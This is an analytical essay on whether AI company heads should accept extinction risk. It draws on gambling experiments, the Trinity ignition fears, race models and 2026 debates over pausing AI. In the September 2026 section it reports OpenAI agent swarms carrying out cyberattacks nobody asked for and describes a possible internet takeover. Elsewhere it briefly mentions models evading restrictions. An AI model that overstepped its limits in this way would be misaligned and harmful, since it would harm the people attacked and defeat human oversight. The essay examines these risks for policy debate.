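In the first, 55 students answered 30 general-knowledge questions, each with four possible answers, and said how confident they were. They could then bet either on being right or on a lottery whose chance of winning matched their confidence. A student who was 75% sure could draw a chip from a bag of 100 numbered chips and win with any number up to 75. The lottery's odds were exact and the student's confidence was a hunch, so anyone who dislikes vague odds should take the lottery. When students were at most 50% sure, they usually did. When they were at least 75% sure,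 they bet on themselves 55% of the time if they were playing for money and 69% of the time if they weren't.

In a later experiment, Heath and Tversky recruited 23 students who considered themselves knowledgeable about politics but not football, or the reverse. The students predicted the winners of 20 football games and 20 political contests, most of them individual states in the 1988 presidential election, and gave a probability for each prediction. They then ranked bets in sets of three, all with the same stated chance of winning: one on a prediction in their strong subject, one on a prediction in their weak subject, and one on a lottery.

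| Type of bet | Times ranked first | How often it would have won |
|---|---|---|
| Strong subject | 192 | 60% |
| Lottery | 74 | 69% |
| Weak subject | 79 | 64% |

The students preferred to bet on their strong subject, though it was the worst of the three bets. They were overconfident in both subjects, but more so in the one they knew well. They gave up about 15% of their expected winnings by betting on their own expertise.

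The head of an AI company is gambling on a subject that they know better than almost anyone. If these results carry over, the lack of firm odds could make the gamble more attractive to them than a lottery with the same estimated risk. But the results may not carry over, because the participants were students playing for a few dollars. Heath and Tversky also think that people like betting on their own subject because an expert can take credit for a win and blame a loss on bad luck, but extinction would leave nobody to accept that excuse. And an executive who knows how to build an AI system may still feel ignorant about whether it will kill people, and so might prefer the lottery.

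Earlier tests had mixed up competence with control, because people betting on their own ability usually have some control over the result. Klein, Cerully, Monin and colleagues (2010) separated the two in three experiments and found that competence and dislike of vague odds each have their own effect. Fox and Tversky (1995) found that people disliked a vague bet when they saw a clearer one beside it, but that the dislike seemed to disappear when they considered the vague bet alone. A company head deciding whether to train the next model has no bet with clear odds to compare it with, and so may hardly notice how vague the odds are.

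### Going ahead without a figure

Someone who doesn't know the odds can also go ahead without ever accepting a figure. When Lila Ibrahim, the chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, was asked about the chance that AI wipes out humanity, she replied, "It's not zero", and added that anything beyond that would be a guess (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out...*). Her answer is candid, but "not zero" covers both one in a billion and one in two, so nobody, including Ibrahim, can compare it with an acceptable probability. She says one question that keeps her up at night is whether the company is doing everything it can to reduce the risks. A person could sincerely worry about that for years without deciding how much risk would be too much.

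Dario Amodei goes further and rejects the comparison to a gamble. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he recalls that when he was deciding whether to work on AI, some people compared building it to rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thought this was fundamentally wrong, because the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Whether humans lose control of a model, for instance, depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what happens inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He writes that good choices can make the risk very small, though not precisely zero.

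Amodei is right that the chance of extinction is not a fixed number. Suppose a careless launch carries a 20% chance of extinction and a careful one 2%. Asking a leader whether they would accept 20% ignores the option they would actually choose. Someone who agrees with Amodei could consistently refuse the gamble in Harris's story and still run an AI company, because they expect to lower the odds before they launch.

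But the careful launch still has a 2% risk. Once the leader has taken every precaution they are going to take, they have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, which is the button question with a smaller number. Calling that risk "very small" doesn't answer the question, because the phrase could describe both 2% and one in a million, and 2% is 20,000 times as large.

Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, "we would stop". That is a real commitment, but it concerns whether safe AI is possible at all. A leader could be sure that developers will eventually build safe AI and still doubt that the model about to come out of training is safe. Amodei seems to recognise the difference, since the same essay argues for slowing down during what he calls the most treacherous part of the journey. But a leader who is prepared to hold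 back a particular model needs some idea of how much doubt would justify doing so.

That idea can be rough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to go on either. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities from expert judgement, and they have no alternative when doing nothing carries risks too. Royle quotes Amodei's own estimate of a 25% chance that the future goes "really, really badly".

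Heath and Tversky mention two older findings that bear on the dice argument. Top managers, who regularly bet on very uncertain ventures, resist any comparison between business decisions and games of chance. People who bet on a die before rolling it stake more than people who bet after the roll but before seeing the result, although the odds are the same. Amodei's objection to dice resembles the managers' attitude, but that doesn't make it wrong, because a developer's precautions can change the risk from AI, whereas betting early can't change how a die lands. Still, people who control part of a risk may come to feel that they control all of it.

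### The fear at Trinity

Scientists have faced a possibly world-ending decision at least once before. In 1942 about eight physicists were meeting in Berkeley to discuss the atomic bomb when one of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to make more nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

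Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to travel to a lake in Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, a Nobel-winning physicist and his superior on the project. (Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates this trip to July 1943. The 1942 date comes from a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, one of the Berkeley group, that appears in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.) Meanwhile, Bethe worked through the problem and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely". By Bethe's account, Teller was soon convinced, and so was Oppenheimer when he got back.

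Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later set out the calculation in detail. Fusion can spread through the air only if each region of hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which radiate energy as they move among the nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. They didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately overestimated the danger. They used a high estimate of how often colliding nuclei would react, and assumed that every reaction released about as much energy as nitrogen fusion could.

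Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was thinnest above 100 billion degrees, where losses were only about 1.6 times gains. But no bomb could get the air anywhere near that hot. Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air or water around an atomic bomb at roughly a million degrees. A bomb would also have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius all at once, because fast particles would carry their energy out of a smaller one. On the physicists' figures, that would take more than a thousand tonnes of nuclear material, even if every atom split and all the energy went into the air. The Trinity bomb, which the Manhattan Project tested in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

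Their report nevertheless ended by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations. Häggström takes this as a sign that the people in charge of Trinity went ahead without being sure. He sees a similar caveat in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model probably couldn't yet replicate itself and gather resources, but that further research was needed.

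The report dates from August 1946, a year after Trinity, which weakens his case. Earlier calculations may have had the same gaps, but it is unclear how closely they matched the later version. Bethe insisted that the physicists had settled the matter before the test, and he said yes when Horgan asked whether he had been completely certain. Enrico Fermi took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, but as a joke to relieve the tension. But James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, was so stunned by the length of the flash that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

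### Three in a million

Trinity's reputation as a gamble with the world comes largely from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, in which the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. Buck wrote that Compton told her he would not have proceeded if calculation had shown more than about three chances in a million that the explosion would vaporise the earth. By her account, the calculated figure was slightly lower, and the project continued.

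If the story is true, Compton is a rare case of someone with real authority over such a decision who named an acceptable probability, and his limit was strict. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Aaronson's 2% is more than 6,000 times Compton's limit, and the 20% in Harris's story is more than 60,000 times that limit.

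There are good reasons to doubt it, though. The limit appears in Buck's paraphrase, not in Compton's own words. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, since many of her quotations repeat his 1956 memoir almost verbatim (though that may be a reason to trust the quotations themselves). Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that Compton had never seen the calculations. Buck's article also has Compton saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. That sounds as if he would accept no risk at all, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of three in a million. Retellings have added mistakes, such as Horgan's figure of one in three million.

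Bethe's deeper objection was to assigning odds at all. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", he wrote in 1976. That is correct about nitrogen, but a probability can also describe what somebody knows. Bethe had done the calculation and was certain, while Compton, who hadn't seen it, still had some doubt. Reading it might have reduced Compton's risk estimate to almost nothing without any change to the bomb.

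This is where AI differs most from Trinity. Nitrogen behaves the same way however careful the bomb's builders are, so the risk of ignition was fixed, and the physicists only had to find out what it was. Amodei's point that builders can change the risk applies much more to AI. But AI developers have no equation that puts an upper limit on the danger.

### When the reassuring calculation is wrong

Even Bethe's "impossible" assumes that he hadn't made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for this. When a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance *if the report's argument is sound*. The full chance is:

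P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Multiplying the two gives one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received the scrutiny that the top ones get.

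Bomb designers later made a serious mistake of this kind. In March 1954, the American Castle Bravo test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were experts in an exact science and knew the stakes were high.

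Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people feared that it might create a strange form of matter that would convert the whole planet. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space and the stars have survived. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this argument. Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who can consider the question must live on a planet that survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, under one in a trillion per year, so the error did no harm, but the experts who approved the collider had missed it.

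A calculation can therefore give a probability far smaller than the chance that the calculation is wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure of not having made a mistake.

The best protection against an error in one safety argument is a second argument that doesn't share its weaknesses. Bethe gave one in 1946, when he pointed out that the elements abundant in air and water exist in stars at around 20 million degrees, where they would burn up quickly if they reacted as easily as people feared. He admitted that this argument had its own weakness, because astronomers' knowledge of temperatures inside stars was partly theoretical. He also said that any improved bomb would need a detailed new check before a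 test. More capable AI models also need new checks, because evidence that a less capable model is safe may not apply to them.

Allowing for mistakes matters most when the estimated risk is low. Suppose an AI company calculates a 0.1% chance of extinction, but there is a 10% chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 10% chance of extinction. The overall risk is then about 1.1%, or eleven times what the company calculated. Under the same assumptions, an estimate of 20% would fall slightly, to 19%. A leader who believes that the risk is between 0.1% and 20% should therefore doubt the low end of that range most.

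### Tegmark's Compton constant

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, has since turned to AI. In 2025 he urged the companies building superintelligence to calculate what he calls the Compton constant, "the probability that we will lose control over it". According to PC Gamer, he said that it isn't enough for them to say "we feel good about it". He calculated the danger himself at 90%.

The name is a little misleading. Compton's three in a million, if he ever said it, was the most risk he would accept, whereas Tegmark is asking how much risk there is. A company could publish a figure of 5% without saying whether it considers 5% too high. The number also isn't constant if Amodei is right that precautions change it. And it measures the chance of losing control, which is different from the button's chance of extinction.

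The risk from superintelligence is harder to estimate because AI has no theory comparable to nuclear physics. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could check whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere by comparing the energy that hot air gains with the energy it loses, and they could exaggerate the danger wherever they were unsure. Nobody knows which quantities to compare for a superintelligence. Any estimate would rest heavily on judgement, so two companies could arrive at 0.1% and 20% without either making an arithmetic error.

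As Ord and colleagues suggest, it would help to have independent groups repeat the estimate, and to have one team try to show that the system is safe while another tries to show that it is dangerous. People can also use the same method to predict smaller, more common accidents, then check those predictions against what happens. If a company's method implied that its models would hardly ever get around their restrictions, but staff caught them doing so every month, the company would have good reason to distrust the method's estimate of the extinction risk.

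Even a poor estimate would make the decision harder to avoid, because a chief executive who signs a document putting the chance of extinction at 5% and then launches has accepted that risk.

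## When rivals have buttons too

That executive might defend the launch by saying somebody else would otherwise have taken a bigger risk. The defence depends on three claims: somebody will build superintelligence anyway, the executive's company would build it more safely than its rivals would, and if the company builds it, its rivals won't.

Suppose our button carries a 5% chance of extinction and a rival's carries a 10% chance. If we hold back, the rival presses with probability r, so holding back carries a risk of 10% × r. If the rival is certain to press, that risk is 10%, and pressing first would halve it. If the rival has only a 30% chance of pressing, the risk of holding back is 3%, and pressing would raise it to 5%. The two choices are equally dangerous when r is 50%, so a leader who cares only about avoiding extinction should press if the rival is more likely than not to do so.

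But this calculation assumes that the rival won't press its button after we press ours. If both companies press and the two dangers are independent, the chance of surviving both is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%.

| Who presses | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% |
| Only us | 5% |
| Only the rival | 10% |
| Both | 14.5% |

It is worse for both of us to press than for only the more dangerous rival to press, so the argument for pressing depends mostly on whether it would stop the rival from pressing. Suppose the rival would certainly press if we held back, and would still press with probability k after we pressed. The total risk if we press is then 5% + 9.5% × k, which is below the 10% risk of holding back only if k is below about 53%. We would therefore have to stop the rival nearly half the time. If the rival had only an 80% chance of pressing to begin with, k would have to be below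 32%.

A rival might give up after losing the race, or the winner's AI might protect everyone from the loser's. Amodei expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best defences against carelessly built ones. That is plausible if the winner is far enough ahead, though a system able to stop every other company would itself be alarmingly powerful. So far, successful AI products have mostly attracted competitors. Google, for example, rushed out its own chatbot after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

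A leader's claim that their company is safer than its rivals deserves suspicion because so many leaders can make it. If the heads of five companies each press the button because they think their own company is the safest, at least four of them are wrong. Rushing can also eliminate a real safety advantage. If a company could build superintelligence at a 5% risk of extinction with plenty of time, but at 10% in a rush, then rushing makes it no safer than a rival whose risk is 10%.

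The argument that "somebody will build it anyway" doesn't account for when they would build it. If the rival needs five more years, and research in that time would cut its risk from 10% to 4%, holding back is safer than pressing the button now at a 5% risk, even though the rival is certain to press. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time well.

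### Holding back together

Even if all three claims are true, the safest outcome is that nobody presses. Imagine two leaders who care only about survival, and whoever presses first shuts the other out. Both will hold back if each is confident that the other will, and the risk is then zero, but if each thinks the other will probably press, both will rush to be first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but who may each leave to chase a hare.

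People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, which is a different game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating even when the other is certain to cooperate. A leader in that position wants the prize enough to press even if everyone else holds back, so they would also press if they had the only button.

A verifiable agreement not to press the button would help to distinguish leaders who would press only for fear of rivals from those who would press anyway. The first kind should be glad to sign, so a leader who refused an agreement they believed rivals could not secretly break would be showing that they wanted to press regardless. But no real agreement can be verified perfectly, so a leader who refuses can always blame the verification.

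The same reasoning applies to countries. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines the view that a nation, usually the United States, should try above all to reach human-level AI before anyone else. One of the view's four assumptions is that another country is racing or soon will be. The paper argues that racing faces severe problems even if one accepts much of its supporters' worldview, and even if one considers only the nation's own interest.

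*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the players race however large the catastrophe is. To see how this can happen, suppose a rival is certain to press the button if we don't, and the rival's button is exactly as dangerous as ours. The chance of extinction is then the same whichever of us presses, so however terrible extinction is, only the prize for coming first affects our choice.

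### A model of the race

The dangers in these examples are fixed in advance, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets the competitors choose how careful to be. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

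Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. The teams are then in identical positions and all choose the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

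s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams are completely safe. With full enmity and µ at 2, two teams take every precaution, but five teams choose a safety level of 40%, leaving a 60% chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everybody's. With µ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

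| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them usually make the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' capabilities also makes it more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a strong reason to skimp on safety, since that is its best chance of winning, and a leading team that can see a rival just behind it has to hurry. There are exceptions. For example, when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

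Suppose every team in the model knows everything, and the leader is ahead by Δ and has safety level s. To overtake, the second team would have to be less careful than the leader by more than Δ, so its AI would work with a probability of at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. With full enmity, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 30%. With half the enmity, the same lead allows 60%.

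These percentages illustrate the model's logic and aren't forecasts. The model also omits the choice that matters most for the button question, which is whether to build AI at all. Its teams can only decide how carefully to build it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, or merging them. OpenAI made a similar promise in its 2018 charter, which said that if another safety-minded project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping.

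### Companies founded to beat one another

People have repeatedly founded new AI companies because they distrusted the existing ones. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In a May 2015 email that later came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. Amodei and colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, launched xAI in 2023.

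In his email, Altman states the first claim of the argument outright and hints at the second. He doesn't explain why a new company would make Google stop. Google did not stop, and neither did OpenAI after its former staff founded Anthropic. Each founder may have been right about the others' failings, but in terms of the race model, the number of rivals grew from one to four.

Amodei says Anthropic was founded to lower the risk from everyone's AI through a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its good practices. This rationale doesn't depend on those competitors stopping AI development. He gives recruitment as an example of how the copying happens. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice.

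Suppose, in the earlier example, that the rival presses its button whatever we do, but that our influence makes it more careful. Our entry then reduces the total risk only if it cuts the rival's risk from 10% to below about 5.3%. So a company that adds a 5% risk of its own has to nearly halve its rival's. Good hiring practices might contribute to that, but it is a large reduction to expect from them.

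Amodei admits that being in front gives a company more power to raise its rivals' standards but also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, which induces others to do both. He thinks this is a poor trade because Anthropic's best practices are still woefully inadequate. Whether he is right depends on how much Anthropic speeds up the field, and nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic.

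### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis declined to sign. Musk signed it and launched xAI a few months later.

Hassabis later explained that he thought only the signatories would have stopped, whereas a useful pause needed the whole world, including China, and somebody to monitor it. He also thought a pause could backfire, because if chips and data centres kept improving during a ten-year moratorium, a talented teenager in a garage would have the power of a data centre by the end. He called the current race "insane", but said it at least had only a few leading companies, whose heads all knew one another.

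The letter had already addressed part of this by asking for a verifiable pause that included all the key actors, with governments stepping in if the labs couldn't arrange one quickly. The objection to a ten-year pause is also much weaker against a six-month one, because chips would hardly change in that time. But Hassabis had a good point about the number of competitors. In the race model, too, a pause that replaced a few careful teams with dozens of unknown ones would usually do more harm than good. His point about competitors knowing one another is less certain, because in the model trust makes a race safer, but knowing exactly how close your rivals are can make it more dangerous.

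We can't infer much about how worried someone was from their refusal to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people most convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone, also refused, because he thought nothing less than an enforced government ban would work.

Another of Amodei's reasons, he says in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was that in 2023 it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. He argues that the models of the day couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair argument against pausing technical work, but a weaker answer to those who wanted time for laws and treaties, which take years and don't require a dangerous model to experiment on.

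At a joint appearance at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said it would be better to go a little more slowly, but that this would take coordination. Amodei agreed but pointed to foreign adversaries building the same technology, and neither man offered to slow down alone.

### September 2026

In July, employees of the companies asked for the means to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,171 signatories, warned that AI could soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. It said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow that acceleration on its own, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing it together. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it.

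Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September, a few days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

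He does not ask for a halt. "Pacing", in the essay, means leaving enough time to make each model safe and to have outsiders confirm it. He proposes three steps, which differ in whose cooperation they need:

| Step | What it involves | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts with access like an employee's check safety practices and report incidents | Anthropic committed to this alone |
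| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies set common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress | The other companies, with government support, because some coordination is legally difficult |
| Global coordination | Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments and ways to verify them | Governments, including China's |

The step Anthropic took alone lets outsiders check its work but doesn't by itself slow AI development. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought the easiest agreement to reach with China would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on self-improving AI would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each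 side keep its deterrent.

Amodei's rivals responded to his essay within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared. Altman followed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis said that evening that the essay "points towards the right path forward", though the details needed work. In his post, reproduced in full in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026), Altman said that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. According to ABC News, he also said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety.

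According to the essay, there is a limit to how far even a joint slowdown among democracies could go. Berkowitz quotes Amodei as saying that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. This is nearly the same as the race model's rule for the leading team, whose lead limits how cautious it can be. In the model, though, the limit also depends on enmity, so a leader who dreaded the rival's success less could be more cautious with the same lead.

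The argument therefore depends partly on how much the United States should fear a Chinese lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. He says it is unclear how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination, since a country's power also depends on things like factories, energy and alliances. He also questions whether the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant. If it wouldn't, an American victory could end as badly as a Chinese one.

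### Racing while asking to slow down

Critics noticed that none of the companies had left the race. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, observed that Amodei's limits depended on the whole industry coordinating, and that a warning must at some point lead a company to do something differently. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a $30 trillion market. He was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine. But in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the newsletter that accompanied his article, he noted that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share sale, and argued that nobody can rely on the industry to restrain itself. (Altman had just said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.)

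David Sacks, a former Trump official, attacked from the opposite side. He thought a slowdown would let China catch up, and he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know the whole thing was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

The companies' best reply is that one company slowing down changes little. If one of four equally advanced companies stops, the other three reach superintelligence at about the same time as before, and the one that stopped has less influence over how they do it. Hassabis made this objection to the pause letter, and it is mostly right for a company in the middle of the pack.

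It is weaker for the company in front. If a company with a six-month lead stops for six months, the first superintelligence could arrive up to six months later, and the company still reaches it no later than anyone else. A longer pause would add no further delay, because the second company would get there first. So if Anthropic was winning, as Karpf said, it could have delayed superintelligence somewhat without anyone's agreement. The delay might be longer if the leader's progress was spurring the others on, as Mowshowitz believes. But the leader would then have no lead left to let it be careful later, when caution might matter more.

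Racing or calling for a slowdown doesn't show what a leader would do if they had the only button. Someone who fears rivals and someone who just wants superintelligence would both keep racing while others race. Both could also endorse a treaty, the first sincerely and the second because they would give up nothing by supporting a treaty that may never exist. In the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin warned that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

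By December there was more talk and some voluntary action, but no binding limit. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators, and that the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes VandeHei and Allen's conclusion that the builders "don't trust themselves, or each other" in an unregulated race, and adds that perhaps the companies just want rules that keep new competitors out.

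The requests had become more specific. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of that column, Amodei wanted a pause of 60 to 90 days before any company used a new model to develop the next one, and suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders said that labs should prove their safety measures work before building smarter systems. Anthropic also reported delaying its next training run by six weeks. Earlier appeals had produced no new laws. Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture, arguing that compliance costs would hurt small developers most.

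Amodei still rejected a full stop. His November essay calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are so great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. On 7 December, though, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause in frontier development if it came with a verifiable global freeze that included China. Such a freeze would remove only the first of his reasons, so if he would then accept a pause, fear of rivals must be a large part of his case against one. But agreeing to a temporary pause is easier than giving up superintelligence for good.

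## Keeping the risk and the work apart

Even a leader with no rivals might build superintelligence without deciding to gamble on it. The button puts the whole risk into one act, whereas the head of an AI company spends years hiring researchers, raising money, and approving training runs and releases. If 1,000 such decisions together carried a 10% chance of extinction, spread evenly, each would add just over 0.01%, or about 840,000 expected deaths, without feeling like pressing the button.

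The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined something similar in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by too little for any of them to notice. Together, the torturers cause agony. Parfit thought each torturer was acting wrongly because of what they were doing together, even though his own press made no noticeable difference. A chief executive has less of an excuse than the torturers, since one person makes or oversees all 1,000 decisions.

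So someone could sincerely refuse the button and still do the job. That can be reasonable, because the company learns from each step and can stop before the next, but not if nobody ever adds up the risk from all the steps. This failure can happen in one person's mind or across a whole company. *Psychological compartmentalisation* means keeping a belief apart from conduct that seems to conflict with it. A person might tell a journalist that AI could kill everyone, then approve a bigger training run the same day without connecting the two. *Organisational compartmentalisation* means dividing work and information so that nobody decides on the whole risk, even if every employee thinks clearly about their own part.

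### Living with a contradiction

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957) that people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions clash, and relieve it by changing whatever is easiest to change. A smoker who learns that smoking is harmful can quit, doubt the research, or decide that quitting would make them gain weight. The head of an AI company who thinks AI might kill everyone could resign, lower their estimate of the risk, or decide that their rivals would be worse.

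Festinger and James Carlsmith tested the theory in 1959. They gave students an hour of very dull tasks, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that it had been fun. On a scale from −5 to +5, the students who got $20 later rated the tasks at about zero, while those who got $1 rated them at 1.35. Festinger argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie but $1 wasn't, so the students who got $1 came to believe what they had said. If that is right, idealists at AI companies are under more pressure to deceive themselves than colleagues who are there for the money. Those colleagues can admit that the work is dangerous and still have a reason to do it.

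A 2024 test by Vaidis and colleagues, in 39 laboratories with nearly 4,900 participants, has weakened the case for the theory. The experimenters asked some people to write an essay against their own opinion, stressing that they could refuse, and simply told others to write it. Festinger's theory predicts that the people with a choice will change their minds more, since the others can blame the experimenter. Both groups ended up closer to the essay's position than people who had written about something neutral, but having a choice made no significant difference. So opinions do seem to follow actions, though perhaps not because of the discomfort Festinger described.

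Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, asked how people with ordinary moral standards manage to do harm without feeling guilty. He listed eight ways, which he called mechanisms of moral disengagement. The examples below are invented:

| Mechanism | How it might sound at an AI company |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | "This will cure cancer." |
| Mild language | "There is some tail risk." |
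| Comparison with something worse | "Our rivals are far less careful." |
| Passing responsibility upwards | "It's for governments to set the limits." |
| Spreading responsibility around | "I only work on one part of the model." |
| Playing down the harm | "People always panic about new technology." |
| Dehumanising the victims | "Humans are just a stage in evolution." |
| Blaming the victims | "Voters had their chance to stop us." |

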